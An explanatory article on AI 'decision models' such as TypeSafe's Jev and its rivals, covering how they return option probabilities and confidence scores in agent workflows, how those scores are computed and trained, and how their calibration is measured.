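# Confidence scores from AI decision models in agent workflows: calibration and reliability

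## What decision models are and where agents use them

A decision model is a machine-learning model that reads text and returns a probability for each answer on a list fixed in advance, without generating any text. For the question of whether "tabsfsclkj" is a spam comment, for example, the model might return 0.98 for "yes" and 0.02 for "no" (Understanding AI, 2026). The startup TypeSafe AI made the category known in September 2026 with Jev, which it calls a "System One model" after the psychologist Daniel Kahneman's term for fast, intuitive thinking. Willison (2026), in *Jev introduces a new shape of LLM*, preferred "decision model", which Cloudflare also calls its own models.

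Decision models are useful in agent workflows. An agent workflow is a program in which a language model works through a task in several steps and calls tools, such as a database search or a payment system, while ordinary code connects the steps. Some steps need prose. Many others, called decision steps, need only the answer to a closed question, which the code uses to choose between paths.

A customer writes to an online shop's support agent, "I sent the headphones back two weeks ago and still don't have my money. This is the third time I've asked." Before anyone writes a reply, the agent has to route the ticket to a team, choose which tool to use next, and decide whether to issue a refund. The reply is a job for a text-writing model, but the agent can make these three decisions without writing any text.

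### One request and its answer

The developer sends the model two things. One is the state, meaning the text or data to judge, which here is the customer's message, the order record and the shop's refund policy. The state has to be complete because Jev keeps no memory between requests, but it should leave out irrelevant material because that lowers accuracy, according to Tom's Hardware's *TypeSafe AI's Jev offers an alternative to LLMs*.

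The other thing is a set of questions, each with its type and its allowed answers. Jev has three types, and Cloudflare's *Clef-omni adds audio and video input, Clef-flash is now cheaper* documents the same three for Cloudflare's rival models, which accept requests in Jev's format:

- A yes/no question returns the probability that the answer is yes. Jev's name for it is Noul, short for Bernoulli, the mathematician whose name is on the probability distribution for two outcomes.
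- A choice question returns one option from the developer's list, a probability for every option, and a separate confidence value.
- A rating question (Score) returns a probability for each level of an ordered scale, and an average of the levels weighted by those probabilities.

For the headphones ticket, a request with four questions and its response could look like this. The numbers are invented.

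| Question | Type | Option probabilities returned |
|---|---|---|
| Which team should handle this? | choice | billing 0.78, shipping 0.20, technical 0.02 |
| Which tool should the agent use next? | choice | look up the return parcel 0.64, issue refund 0.31, send policy text 0.05 |
| Does the policy entitle this customer to a refund now? | yes/no | yes 0.88 (so no 0.12) |
| How upset is the customer, from 1 to 4? | rating | 1: 0.05, 2: 0.15, 3: 0.55, 4: 0.25; weighted score 3.0 |

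The probabilities in each row sum to 1. The weighted score in the last row is 1 × 0.05 + 2 × 0.15 + 3 × 0.55 + 4 × 0.25 = 3.0. A model that put half its probability on level 2 and half on level 4 would also return 3.0, so code that uses only the score can't distinguish a fairly clear case from a split one.

The model evaluates the questions in parallel, and GoogleWatchBlog's *Gemini* (2026) describes the questions in Google's version as independent of one another. The answers can therefore be inconsistent, and the developer has to check for this. For example, a response could favour "issue refund" as the next tool but assign a probability of only 0.3 to the customer being entitled to one.

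The developer also writes the part that acts:

```
if refund_due >= 0.95 and order_total < 100:
    issue_refund()
elif refund_due <= 0.05:
    send_policy_text()
else:
    send_to_person()
```

The 0.95 is a threshold, the value above which the software acts without further checks. Escalation means handing the middle cases to a person or to a stronger, slower model. The headphones ticket scored 0.88, so it goes to a person. Tom's Hardware uses 85% in its refund example. With that figure in the first line instead of 0.95, the shop would refund the same ticket immediately if the order was under $100. Either threshold is reliable only if the model is right about 88% of the time when it reports 0.88.

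A gate is a decision step that allows or stops an action the agent has proposed. Amazon's AWS built its Strands Decider for this purpose. According to the newsletter AI Central, the model answers yes or no before each tool call to whether the call's arguments are valid and whether the call comes too early. According to РБК-Україна's *Google представила Gemini Decisions API*, Google already runs its own decision model as a router inside Gemini Notebook, where the company credits it with cutting latency on everyday requests by 40%, and as a protective layer in Search that looks for suspicious activity.

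Sources conflict on whether Jev's yes/no scores take values between 0 and 1. *What Gemini Decision 1 means for AI classification* (Owen, 2026) relays Willison's November finding that Jev and OpenAI's model return exactly 1.0 or 0.0 to yes/no questions, while Google's returned values such as 0.92 and 0.05. If this is right, thresholds of 0.95 and 0.55 would give the same results on Jev. But Willison's September post describes a number anywhere between 0 and 1, and he used Jev's yes/no answers to rank San Francisco Bay Area cities from best to worst, which is hard to do with only two values. Perhaps Jev changed between the two reports, or perhaps the second-hand account left out a qualification. Developers should settle this for the version they use by sending it a few dozen requests.

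### Why developers moved these steps off text-writing models

A large language model (LLM) can answer all four questions above, and until September 2026 that was the usual method. But an LLM produces text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time, and the program has to parse that text into a value it can use. Sometimes the text is malformed or names an option that wasn't on the list.

An agent may make dozens of these decisions in one task, so the time each one takes matters. AI Central reports OpenAI's figures for its small model GPT-6 Luna as 1.6 seconds per call in ordinary use and 150 milliseconds when restricted to fixed answers. Forty decisions in a row would take 64 seconds in ordinary use and 6 seconds with fixed answers.

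*Introducing System One Models and Jev* (Almeida, 2026) claims that Jev takes 70 to 500 milliseconds from request to response, against 3 to 329 seconds for leading LLMs. Almeida, TypeSafe's founder, notes that the company generally ran its published tests from laptops on the US West Coast, close to its servers. Cloudflare, which sells a competing product, measured a median of 524 milliseconds for Jev, slightly above that range. Both companies have a commercial interest in the results. Response time also increases with input length. Cloudflare's larger model takes a median of 152 milliseconds on about 800 tokens and 1,635 milliseconds on about 16,000.

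Jev costs $0.042 per million input tokens, and output is free. If a ticket and its records come to 2,000 tokens, a million tickets cost $84. Almeida compares this with LLM input prices of $0.20 to $10, which slightly overstates Jev's advantage, since Willison points to an OpenAI text model, GPT-5 Nano, at $0.05. A one-word answer from GPT-5 Nano costs nearly the same as one from Jev. Jev saves much more when the LLM would have written hundreds of tokens of reasoning first, as AI Central says agents typically do. Almeida concedes that TypeSafe can't prove its price isn't subsidized.

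The limited evidence from users supports the makers' claims. Praneet Sharma, an engineer at the software company Vercel, replaced an OpenAI model with Jev in a classifier that checks whether commands are safe, and found Jev more accurate and 5 to 18 times faster, according to ETV Bharat's *Ex-OpenAI Researcher Launches Jev, A Chatbot That Makes Decisions Instead Of Text* (2026). The writer at Understanding AI moved a spam filter from Google's Gemini 3 Flash to Jev for speed and cost, and also because the probability made it easier to handle comments the model was unsure about. Unlike speed and cost, that last benefit depends on the probability being reliable.

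### From one model to a crowded market

TypeSafe released Jev on 15 September 2026 (its own post is dated the 14th). Demand was heavy, and the company opened general sign-ups on 20 September, paused them two days later and restored them on the 27th. By then, rival products had started to appear. In the table below, the rows for Jev and Cloudflare are based on the makers' own pages, and the rest come from AI Central and from Mynavi News' *Google、判断・分類向け「Gemini Decisions API」公開 1リクエストで最大1,000問* (2026). All response times are the sellers' claims.

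| Release (2026) | Maker and model | Price per million input tokens | Response time | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 Sept | TypeSafe, Jev | $0.042 | 70–500 ms | Almeida |
| 24 Sept | Fastino, GLiNER2.5-Decide | no figure reported | no figure reported | AI Central |
| 29 Sept | Liquid AI, d1 | no figure reported | no figure reported | AI Central |
| 29 Sept (preview) | OpenAI, Decisions API | $0.10 | 150 ms | AI Central; price from Mynavi News |
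| 1 Oct | Cloudflare, Clef | $0.240 | 209 ms median at launch | Cloudflare |
| 1 Oct | Cloudflare, Clef-flash | $0.038 (first $0.090) | 39 ms median | Cloudflare |
| 1 Oct | Perplexity, pplx-decider-v1-27b | $0.04 | no figure reported | AI Central |
| 1 Oct | AWS, Strands Decider 2B | runs on the user's own hardware | about 115 ms | AI Central |
| Oct | Microsoft, Microsoft-Decision-1 | $0.042 | no figure reported | Mynavi News |
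| 11 Nov | Google, Gemini Decision 1 | $0.10 | 150–250 ms | Mynavi News |

Sources disagree on when OpenAI's service launched. AI Central reports a limited preview on 29 September, while Mynavi News reports a beta in October. The service was generally available by mid-November. Cloudflare, Perplexity and AWS published their models' weights, the learned numbers that make up a model, so anyone with suitable hardware can run them. The later releases also accept more types of input. Cloudflare's Clef-omni, which Plushcap's *Cloudflare Blog* dates to 9 October, takes audio and video at $0.150 per million tokens. Google's model takes audio, video and PDFs, and accepts up to 1,000 questions in one request.

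Tom's Hardware's *Jev-like decision models are flooding the AI market* explains that rivals could move this fast because most of them adapted an existing small language model, usually a version of Alibaba's Qwen. The article also covers a dispute over who designed Jev's architecture first. Nandakishor Mukkunnoth, founder of ConvAI Innovations, says he designed it a year earlier, and points to a March 2025 paper on a model that estimates probabilities for sales work. Software that sorts text into categories is far older than both Jev and the model in that paper, but according to Understanding AI, Jev added the ability to work on a new question without any training on examples of that question.

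### Accuracy, probability, confidence and calibration

Willison complains that Jev returns only a number, whereas an LLM will at least give a justification for its answer, however unreliable. This matters for the support agent because if Jev marks a message as spam, nobody can see which part of the message led to that result. The only way to check Jev's scores is to compare many of them with what turned out to be true, and that first requires distinguishing four terms.

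Accuracy is the share of answers in a set that are right, so it doesn't show which ones are wrong.

An option probability is the number the model assigns to one allowed answer in one case, like the 0.88 for the headphones refund. A confidence score is a single number meant to show how far to trust the answer as a whole. The two aren't necessarily the same, though developers often treat them as if they were. Cloudflare's choice questions return both, and a threshold that suits one may not suit the other.

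Calibration is the match between stated probability and observed frequency. Suppose the shop collects 1,000 tickets for which the model gave "refund due" a probability of 0.8, and a person then checks each one. If the model is calibrated, about 800 of those customers were due a refund. A single ticket can't show whether the model is calibrated, because even a calibrated model is wrong on about one in five of the tickets it scores at 0.8.

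An accurate model can still be poorly calibrated. If two models are each right on 90% of tickets, and one gives every answer a confidence of 0.99 while the other gives 0.90, only the second is calibrated. With a threshold of 0.95, the shop's code would act on every answer from the first model and none from the second. A calibrated model can also be uninformative. If 10% of tickets deserve a refund, a model that returns 0.10 for every ticket is perfectly calibrated but doesn't help identify which ones do.

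TypeSafe's launch post uses the word more loosely. Its comparison table explains "calibrated" as "higher confidence means higher accuracy", which is a weaker property. A model whose 0.99 answers are right 80% of the time and whose 0.90 answers are right 60% of the time has this property, but a refund rule that relied on those scores would make far more errors than they imply. The refund rule needs confidence to match actual accuracy. ETV Bharat reports that the company claims this stronger property, and the launch post elsewhere promises "epistemically honest probabilities".

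### The claim that Jev "can't hallucinate"

Almeida writes that Jev "*can't* hallucinate". This is true in the sense that Jev can't produce fluent text with no basis in fact, such as a nonexistent order number or refund policy, as an LLM can. Jev doesn't write text. It chooses from a fixed list of answers, so if the developer lists three teams, it can't return a fourth. Tom's Hardware credits the confidence figure that comes with every answer, but this seems to be the wrong reason, because a model can attach a confidence figure to an invented answer too.

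A decision model can choose an answer from the allowed list and still be wrong. Jev can give "refund due" a score of 0.97 for a customer who never sent anything back, and the shop then loses money just as it would if a chatbot had made up a refund policy. Tom's Hardware says that Jev can misclassify, can be fooled by deliberate attacks, and can answer the literal wording of a question instead of its meaning. Jev 1.14 answered 90.0% of one test correctly, according to benchmark results that Google published alongside its own model and Mynavi News reported, so one in ten answers was wrong even though it was allowed and well formed.

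In an automated workflow, a wrong answer from the list can be worse than an answer that isn't on it. If an LLM names a tool that doesn't exist, the program fails to find it and raises an error that somebody notices. A wrong answer from the list passes every format check and goes straight to the payment system. The list can also cause the mistake by leaving out the right answer. If the headphones ticket is really about fraud and the options are billing, shipping and technical, the probabilities still sum to 1 across three wrong teams.

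The guarantee also doesn't separate decision models from LLMs as cleanly as the launch post suggests. The spam filter at Understanding AI had used Gemini 3 Flash with structured outputs, a setting that restricts an LLM's answer to a format the developer defines. And how much Jev is restricted depends on the list of options it is given. Willison mentions jevchat, a project by Kyle Pena that turns Jev into a chatbot by having it repeatedly choose the next symbol in a reply. Willison calls the result terrible, but it does write sentences, and restricting Jev to a list of symbols doesn't prevent those sentences from being false.

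## How a model produces a probability for each option

AI companies use the word "confidence" for numbers produced in very different ways, and the number alone doesn't show how it was produced. The headphones ticket's score of 0.88, which the shop's code treats as a probability, could be text that a language model wrote. It could also come from the probabilities of the tokens in the model's answer, from a function that the maker trained to score the options, or from a count of how many criteria the input met.

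### Four sources of a confidence score

The easiest method is to ask an LLM to state its confidence along with its answer. The model produces "90% confident" as it does any other text, by choosing likely next tokens. *Jev's Architecture Unmasked* (Hume, 2026) points out that the probability of writing those words doesn't establish a 90% probability of being right. An LLM could write "90%" after nearly every answer and be right on 60% of them. Almeida, who sells the alternative, calls such figures overconfident and inconsistent, but engineers had similar complaints before decision models reached the market. Spotify's *Building Confidence* (2024) describes scores that changed from one run to the next as unacceptable in financial applications.

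A second method uses the probabilities that the LLM computes for every token in its vocabulary before it writes each token. Some APIs return the logarithms of these probabilities, known as logprobs. Spotify averaged the logprobs of all the tokens in a response instead of adding them up, so that long answers wouldn't score lower just for being long. If an answer has three tokens with probabilities of 0.90, 0.80 and 0.95, adding the logprobs is the same as multiplying the probabilities, and gives 0.68, the probability that the model writes exactly this answer. Averaging the logprobs and converting the result back from a logarithm gives 0.88. Neither number directly estimates how often such answers are right.

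In classification, the developer also has to match each label to tokens, a difficulty that @IT's *「判断に文章は不要」 Jevという確率を返すモデルへの回帰* mentions. Suppose an LLM is about to name a team for the headphones ticket, and its next-token probabilities are 0.55 for "billing", 0.15 for "Billing", 0.14 for "shipping", 0.01 for "technical" and 0.15 for everything else. The developer can get three different scores for billing from this same output. The raw probability of "billing" is 0.55. If the code keeps only the three exact labels and rescales their probabilities to sum to 1, billing gets 0.79. If the code also counts the capitalized spelling, billing gets 0.82.

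In *Solving Real-Time AI Classification for Agentforce*, Pentyala and Zhu describe HyperClassifier, a small Salesforce model that has one special token for each class. It answers with that single token, so the spelling and length of the class name don't matter. They present the design as a way to save time and avoid invalid labels, and don't discuss confidence scores. The ollama-classifier library scores the tokens of ordinary labels, according to *Source code for ollama_classifier.types*. It reports the fraction of each label's tokens that it scored, and marks the result as approximate if any label was only partly scored.

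Extend's *Confidence Scores*, the documentation for a service that extracts data from documents, says the company is phasing out its score based on token probabilities. Extend recommends a different score, which measures how reliably its software recognized the characters on the page. That score doesn't measure whether the software put a value in the right field, so it can be high even when the software reads a $240 deposit correctly but enters it as the total.

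The third source is a trained readout, a small function that converts the model's internal representation of a question into one number per option. Hume believes Jev works this way.

The fourth method is to score each option by the share of its criteria that are met. In the document classifier described in Reducto's *Classify Response Format*, the developer lists criteria for each category, and the system judges whether the document meets each one. A category's confidence is the number of criteria met divided by the number listed. In Reducto's example, a document meets all three criteria for an invoice and one of the three for a contract, so the scores are 1.0 and 0.33.

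This method lets a person see which criteria led to the result, the kind of explanation that Willison found lacking in Jev. But a score of 1.0 doesn't mean that the classification is certain to be right. The two scores add up to 1.33, so they can't be probabilities of mutually exclusive categories. If the developer adds a fourth invoice criterion that the document doesn't meet, the same document's score drops from 1.0 to 0.75. The number of criteria also limits which scores are possible. Reducto's sample code uses two criteria per category and accepts a category at 0.7 or above. The only possible scores are 0, 0.5 and 1.0, so a threshold of 0.7 has the same effect as one of 0.95.

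### The readout, step by step

The design that Hume proposes for Jev starts from a transformer, the type of neural network behind current LLMs. A transformer passes text through a stack of layers. At each layer it holds a list of numbers for every token and updates that list with information from other tokens, a process called attention. In a causal transformer, each token can draw only on the tokens before it. The model would answer the shop's questions in four steps:

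1. **Encode the state.** The model processes the customer's message, the order record and the refund policy once, and stores the intermediate results in memory (the key–value cache).
2. **Encode each question in its own branch.** Every question, with its allowed answers, draws on the stored state but can't draw on the other questions.
3. **Score the options.** The readout turns the final representation of each question into one number per option. These scores can be any size, positive or negative.
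4. **Convert the scores to probabilities.** The standard function for this step is softmax.

For k options with scores z₁ to zₖ, softmax gives option i the probability

```
p_i = exp(z_i) / (exp(z_1) + exp(z_2) + ... + exp(z_k))
```

If billing, shipping and technical have scores of 1.79, 1.10 and 0, the exponentials of those scores are about 6, 3 and 1, which sum to 10. Dividing each by 10 gives probabilities of 0.60, 0.30 and 0.10. For a yes/no question, the formula reduces to 1 / (1 + exp(−z)), where z is the score for yes minus the score for no. A difference of 2.0 gives the probability of 0.88 in the headphones refund example.

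Softmax ensures that the probabilities are positive and sum to 1, but it doesn't make them accurate. Doubling the three scores would keep the teams in the same order but change the probabilities to 0.78, 0.20 and 0.02. The shop's code would accept either set. Only training can set the size of the scores so that the probabilities match how often the answers are right.

The first two steps explain much of the speed. Hume distinguishes reading text from writing it. The model has all the input tokens from the start, so it can process them together within each layer. When an LLM writes, each new token depends on the ones before it, so the model has to run all its layers again for every token. A model that stops after reading and applies a readout avoids these repeated passes.

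Sharing the state also reduces computation. The state comes before the question, so in a causal model its encoding doesn't depend on the question, and every branch can reuse it. With a state of 2,000 tokens and 50 questions of 40 tokens each, the model processes 102,000 tokens if each question is a separate request, but 4,000 if they share one request.

### What Hume inferred from 10,000 calls

TypeSafe hasn't released Jev's weights, so Hume had to infer its design without them. He sent about 10,000 requests to the API, varying input length and question order, and looked for patterns in the response times. He also searched TypeSafe's documentation and earlier research for designs that would fit. He published his analysis on 17 September 2026, two days after Jev's release. Inferring a closed model's design through its API is an established research problem. *Black-Box Inference of LLM Architectural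 Properties with Restrictive API Access* (Ellis, Chaudhari and colleagues, 2026) examines what outsiders can learn when the provider restricts that access.

Response times can show whether questions share a state. A request with 50 questions about a long document would need far more computation than a request with one if the model processed the document again for each question, but only a little more if it processed the document once.

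Part of Hume's account matches TypeSafe AI's documentation. On its opening page, *Introduction*, the company states that Jev evaluates every question in parallel and in isolation against the same state, and that adding questions barely changes the response time. Hume infers the rest, including that the model is a causal transformer, that it encodes the state once for all questions, and that a readout produces the probabilities directly. His design also lets the options within a question influence one another before the model chooses, then calculates the confidence value from the finished distribution.

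Hume calls his account "quite speculative", but he thinks the evidence for shared computation and direct probability outputs is much better than the evidence for his other proposal, that Jev is a sparse mixture of experts. Such a model uses only some of its weights for each token, which reduces the computation needed to run a large model. His main argument for this design, which doesn't rely on measurements of Jev, is that it would suit this kind of task so well that it would be strange if TypeSafe hadn't used it.

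The evidence for a separate readout is also weaker than the evidence for a shared state. An ordinary LLM could store the state and read the probabilities of a single answer token for each question. It would respond quickly without writing any text, and extra questions would add little time. Response times alone can't easily distinguish this design from a separate readout, so Jev's probabilities could come from either. The difference matters less to the developer than it seems, because both kinds of output can be well or badly calibrated.

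### Designs that outsiders can inspect

AWS published the weights of Strands Decider 2B, so anyone can inspect how it works. According to AI Central's *The Decision Engine*, AWS started with Qwen3.5-2B, a language model with about two billion parameters, and replaced the part that generates text with a pointer head of roughly one million parameters. The pointer head scores the options that the developer supplies in the input, whereas a text-generating head scores every token in a large vocabulary. A developer can therefore change the options without retraining the model.

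The new head accounts for about 0.05% of the parameters, so nearly all of the model's capacity to interpret a refund policy is in the layers it shares with Qwen. The head only converts the result into scores. Hume proposes the same general design for Jev, but anyone can inspect Strands Decider to check. The two models may differ greatly in size and training.

AI Central reports that Cloudflare adapted a 27-billion-parameter Qwen model with LoRA, which trains small added matrices and leaves the original weights unchanged. OpenAI restricts its existing text model, GPT-6 Luna, to the answers a developer specifies. Fastino's GLiNER2.5-Decide is a 340-million-parameter encoder that can run on an ordinary processor. Encoders are an older type of transformer in which each token can draw on the text before and after it.

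Pentyala and Zhu explain that Salesforce didn't choose an encoder because traditional encoders often have to cut off prompts longer than a few hundred tokens and tend to match keywords. They give the example of a query about a chief executive's birthdate, where one option contains other biographical details and another is "none of the above". An encoder would probably choose the biographical details because their wording is similar to the query's, even though they don't answer it. Pentyala and Zhu are promoting their own team's design and discussing older encoders, so their argument doesn't show that Fastino's model has the same weakness. But the example shows how a readout can give a high probability to a wrong option when softmax works correctly but the representation behind the scores doesn't capture the question's meaning.

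### One set of probabilities, several confidence scores

A choice question returns a probability for every option, but the shop's code needs one number to compare with a threshold. There are several ways to get one. Take the probabilities from the softmax example, 0.60 for billing, 0.30 for shipping and 0.10 for technical:

- The top probability is 0.60.
- The lead over the second option is 0.60 − 0.30 = 0.30.
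- One minus normalized entropy is about 0.18.

Entropy measures how widely the probability is spread over the options. The formula is H = −Σ pᵢ ln pᵢ, which gives 0.898 here. The maximum entropy for three options is ln 3, or 1.099, when each has a probability of one third. Dividing 0.898 by 1.099 gives 0.82, and subtracting that from 1 gives 0.18.

With a threshold of 0.5, the shop would route this ticket automatically under the first formula and send it to a person under the other two. Lowering the threshold for the second and third formulas wouldn't fully remove the disagreement, because the formulas can also rank tickets differently. Suppose one ticket has probabilities of 0.60, 0.40 and 0, and another has 0.60, 0.20 and 0.20. Both have the same top probability. The second ticket has the larger lead (0.40 against 0.20), but the entropy formula gives the first ticket the higher confidence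 (0.39 against 0.14).

Confidence computed with the entropy formula also depends on how many options the developer lists. If the shop adds seven more teams and the model gives each a probability of practically zero, the entropy stays at 0.898 but the maximum rises to ln 10, or 2.303. The confidence rises from 0.18 to 0.61, although the ticket is just as hard to route. On rating questions, entropy does not depend on the order of the levels, so a ticket split evenly between "slightly upset" and "furious" gets the same confidence as one split evenly between two neighbouring levels.

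The top probability is the only one of these formulas that estimates how often the answer is right. If the model is calibrated, billing is correct on about 60% of tickets like this one. A lead of 0.30 doesn't mean that the answer is right 30% of the time, and an entropy score of 0.18 doesn't mean 18%. These scores can still help separate easy cases from hard ones, but a developer needs labelled cases to find out what accuracy each value corresponds to.

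Jev's responses to choice and rating questions include a field named "confidence". TypeSafe AI lists the field in its introduction without a formula and refers developers to a separate page on how the company reports certainty. @IT describes the value as a measure, from 0 to 1, of how unevenly the probability is distributed. Spring (2026), the project behind a widely used Java framework, published output from a live run that allows a partial check of this description. A customer complained that payouts had been failing for three days, and Jev assigned probabilities of 0.87 to billing and 0.13 to technical, with a confidence of 0.82.

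None of the three formulas above gives 0.82. The top probability is 0.87, the lead is 0.74, and one minus normalized entropy is about 0.65. Rescaling the top probability so that an even three-way split counts as 0 and certainty as 1 gives at most 0.81, even allowing for rounding. One output isn't enough to identify the right formula, but it shows that the two fields aren't interchangeable. With a threshold of 0.85, the ticket would go straight to billing if the code used the option probability, and to a person if it used the confidence field. *A deep dive into Jev, TypeSafe's System One model* (Copes, 2026) shows a response with probabilities of 0.97, 0.02 and 0.01 and a confidence of 0.95. That confidence equals the lead, but Copes notes that the numbers are only illustrative, so they aren't evidence for any formula.

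Answers to yes/no questions have no separate confidence field. Spring explains that the value itself expresses the certainty, with 0.5 meaning undecided. Code that treats a low value as low confidence is therefore wrong, because 0.05 is a confident "no". A tester described in Tech Trenches' *The First AI Model That Scared Me Can’t Write a Sentence* instead used max(p, 1 − p), where p is the returned value, which gives 0.95 for both 0.95 and 0.05. Reports conflict on whether Jev returns only 0 and 1 to yes/no questions. In Spring's live run, it returned 0.95 when asked if the payout complaint was urgent, so the version in use on 21 September could give values in between.

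| Product | Where the number comes from | What the source gives as the formula |
|---|---|---|
| Jev, choice and rating questions | option probabilities | a measure of how uneven the distribution is (@IT); no exact formula in TypeSafe AI's introduction |
| Jev, yes/no questions | probability of yes | the probability itself |
| Reducto's classifier | criteria judged as met or not met | criteria met divided by criteria listed |
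| Spotify's 2024 method | token probabilities | average of the logprobs |
| Extend's older score | token probabilities | "based on token probabilities" |
| ollama-classifier | token probabilities | a value from 0 to 1, with no formula in its type definitions |

### Why some penalties reward honest probabilities

To train a readout, developers show the model cases with known answers and adjust its weights to reduce a penalty. Depending on the penalty they choose, training favors either accurate probabilities or ones that are too extreme.

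Consider a large group of tickets that the model can't tell apart, of which a share q are due a refund. The model has to give all of them the same probability p. One common penalty is the Brier score, the squared difference between the probability and the outcome. It is (1 − p)² when the refund is due and p² when it isn't. The average penalty over the group is

```
q(1 − p)² + (1 − q)p²  =  (p − q)² + q(1 − q)
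```

The second term on the right doesn't depend on p, and the first is zero when p = q and positive otherwise, so the model gets the lowest average penalty by reporting the true share. If 80% of the tickets are due a refund, reporting 0.80 gives an average penalty of 0.160, and reporting 0.99 gives 0.196.

Statisticians call a penalty with this property a proper scoring rule. Many reasonable-looking penalties don't have it. If the penalty were the absolute difference between probability and outcome, not the squared difference, the average would be q(1 − p) + (1 − q)p. For the same tickets, the average penalty would be 0.32 for reporting 0.80 but 0.20 for reporting 1.0, so training would push the model's probabilities toward 1.0.

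Log loss is another proper scoring rule. Its penalty is −ln p when the answer is yes and −ln(1 − p) when it is no. The statistics lesson *Class 85* notes that log loss fails at probabilities of exactly 0 or 1, where it can require the logarithm of zero, while the Brier score still works. A model that gives 0 to something that then happens receives an infinite log loss but a Brier penalty of only 1, so log loss discourages extreme probabilities much more strongly.

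*Class 85* also warns against trusting a score just because it is mathematical, since the same model can be useful to one person and useless to another. For example, the Brier score penalizes an error of 0.05 equally wherever it occurs, but the shop issues refunds only above 0.95, so an error there costs it money while an error around 0.50 changes nothing. A model can therefore have a low average penalty and still give poor probabilities in the range where the software acts.

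### Why rewards for correct answers aren't enough

Developers often train LLMs with reinforcement learning, in which the model produces answers and receives a reward for good ones. If the reward is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, and the model states its confidence separately, the reward is the same whether it states 0.5 or 0.99, so the reward does not train the model to state a confidence that matches its chance of being correct.

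Training that rewards correct answers can distort token probabilities. Suppose the reward is 1 for a correct answer and 0 otherwise. The model answers yes with probability p and no otherwise, and yes is right in a share q of cases. The expected reward is then pq + (1 − p)(1 − q). If q is 0.6, a model that says yes 60% of the time gets an average reward of 0.52, while one that always says yes gets 0.60. Training therefore pushes p towards 1 whenever q is above one half. The model gives more correct answers, but its token probabilities no longer reflect how uncertain the question is.

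In pretraining, a language model learns to predict the next token under log loss, which rewards accurate token probabilities. Calibration can get worse after post-training, the stage that makes a model follow instructions and answer in the way people prefer. The best-known example is in OpenAI's 2023 technical report on GPT-4. OpenAI tested GPT-4 on a set of multiple-choice exam questions and compared the probability of each answer letter with how often that letter was right. The average gap was 0.007 for the pretrained model and 0.074 after post-training. This result covers one model from 2023 and one type of question, so it doesn't show how well current models are calibrated.

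In 2023, Tian and colleagues reported in *Just Ask for Calibration* that chat models' written confidence figures were often better calibrated than their token probabilities, often cutting the calibration error by about half. This matters for products that restrict a chat model to fixed answers, as OpenAI's Decisions API does, because their probabilities may carry over distortions from post-training unless the maker has corrected them.

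*Beyond Binary Rewards* (Damani et al., 2025) changes the reward to include the model's stated confidence. The model reasons in text, then gives an answer and a confidence. It receives 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, minus the squared difference between its stated confidence and that result. If an answer is right with probability q, stating a confidence of q maximizes the expected reward, as in the Brier calculation above, and the expected reward is then q − q(1 − q) = q². This is highest for the answer most likely to be right, so the reward favors both correct answers and calibrated confidence.

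Both parts of the reward are necessary. With the Brier penalty alone, the model could avoid any penalty by writing an obviously wrong answer and stating a confidence of 0. A decision model that reports a probability for every option on a fixed list can't avoid the penalty this way, because it can't choose an easier statement to be scored on.

Damani and colleagues found that their method greatly improved calibration without reducing accuracy, including on types of task absent from the training, whereas ordinary reinforcement learning made calibration worse. Their result also limits Hume's objection to written confidence, because it shows that training can tie an LLM's "90%" to results. The figure still means little if nothing in training did so.

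### What TypeSafe has disclosed about its training

TypeSafe calls its method Reinforcement Learning for Calibrated Decisions (RLCD). Almeida contrasts it with reinforcement learning from human feedback, which rewards responses that human raters prefer, and reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, which rewards outputs that a program can check. He writes that RLCD optimizes for honest probabilities on the short, closed tasks for which TypeSafe built Jev. According to @IT, Almeida was one of 20 co-authors of the paper on InstructGPT, which OpenAI made in 2022 by using human feedback to train GPT-3 to follow instructions.

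This describes the aim of RLCD but not how it works. Hume writes that TypeSafe refuses to share its research. He says the probabilities are trained against outcomes, which would fit a proper scoring rule, but outsiders can't tell if RLCD uses the Brier score, log loss or something else. RLCD's name and aim are similar to those of Damani and colleagues' work, but that isn't evidence that it uses the same method. They trained a model that writes out its reasoning and confidence, and Jev writes neither.

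The source of the training labels matters as much as the formula. A proper scoring rule rewards a model for matching the frequency of the labels it sees, whether or not they are correct. Salesforce considered human labels impractical at its scale, and Pentyala and Zhu report that the company set its quality benchmark for HyperClassifier by consensus among several advanced AI models. If a decision model learned from labels like these, a score of 0.88 would at best mean that the other models would label 88% of such cases "refund due". If those models all misread the refund policy in the same way, the decision model would learn to repeat the error with high confidence.

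## How calibration is measured

A model that answers yes/no questions is calibrated if, among all the cases where it gives "yes" a probability of p, yes is the right answer in a share p of them. With Y = 1 when the right answer is yes, and P for the probability the model returns, the definition is

```
Pr(Y = 1 | P = p) = p     for every value p that the model returns
```

where the bar stands for "among the cases in which". The definition depends on the cases as well as the model. A model can be calibrated over all of a shop's tickets while it overstates the chance of a refund on Spanish tickets and understates it on English ones, because the two errors cancel.

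### The top answer and the other options

For questions with several options, many tests use a weaker definition of calibration. *On Calibration of Modern Neural Networks* (Guo, Pleiss and colleagues, 2017) requires only that the option with the highest probability be right in a share p of the cases where its probability is p.

Testing calibration only on the top answer can miss errors that matter, even on a yes/no question. Suppose a model gives "refund due" a probability of 0.90 on 500 tickets and 0.10 on another 500. A refund is due on 400 of the first 500 and on none of the second 500. The model's top answer is yes for the first group and no for the second, always with a probability of 0.90. It is right on 900 of the 1,000 tickets, so the model passes the test. But code that issues a refund at 0.90 would be wrong on 20% of the tickets it acts on, twice the 10% expected if that probability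 were calibrated.

*Hierarchies of Calibration* (Resin, Yang and Gneiting, 2026) gives a three-option example that fits the shop's routing question. For a group of tickets, the model returns 0.40 for billing, 0.30 for shipping and 0.30 for technical, but billing is the right team for 40% of them, shipping for 50% and technical for 10%. The top answer again passes the calibration check, since its score of 0.40 matches how often billing is right. However, the shop would route more of these tickets correctly by sending them all to shipping.

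An unlikely option can also matter. Rudner and Toner (2024), in *Key Concepts in AI Safety*, point out that a doctor would treat a patient with a 30% chance of eye disease differently from one with a 0.1% chance, although neither is likely to be ill. If the shop wants a person to review every ticket with a fraud probability above 0.10, it needs the fraud probabilities to be calibrated across all tickets, including those where another option is more likely.

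Checking every option takes a separate test for each, and Jev accepts up to 255 options per question, as Tang and Zheng (2026) note in *Typed Decision Models*, a review of 28 early papers. Resin and colleagues suggest testing the top answer and adding two quick checks. The first compares each option's average probability with how often that option is correct overall. The second uses a table of chosen and correct answers to see whether the option the model chooses is also the one most often correct. Both checks would reveal the problem with the shipping tickets.

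The names of calibration tests are used inconsistently. Resin and colleagues found "top-label calibration" used for both the simple test and a stricter one that must hold separately for each chosen answer, so readers need the formula to tell which test was used.

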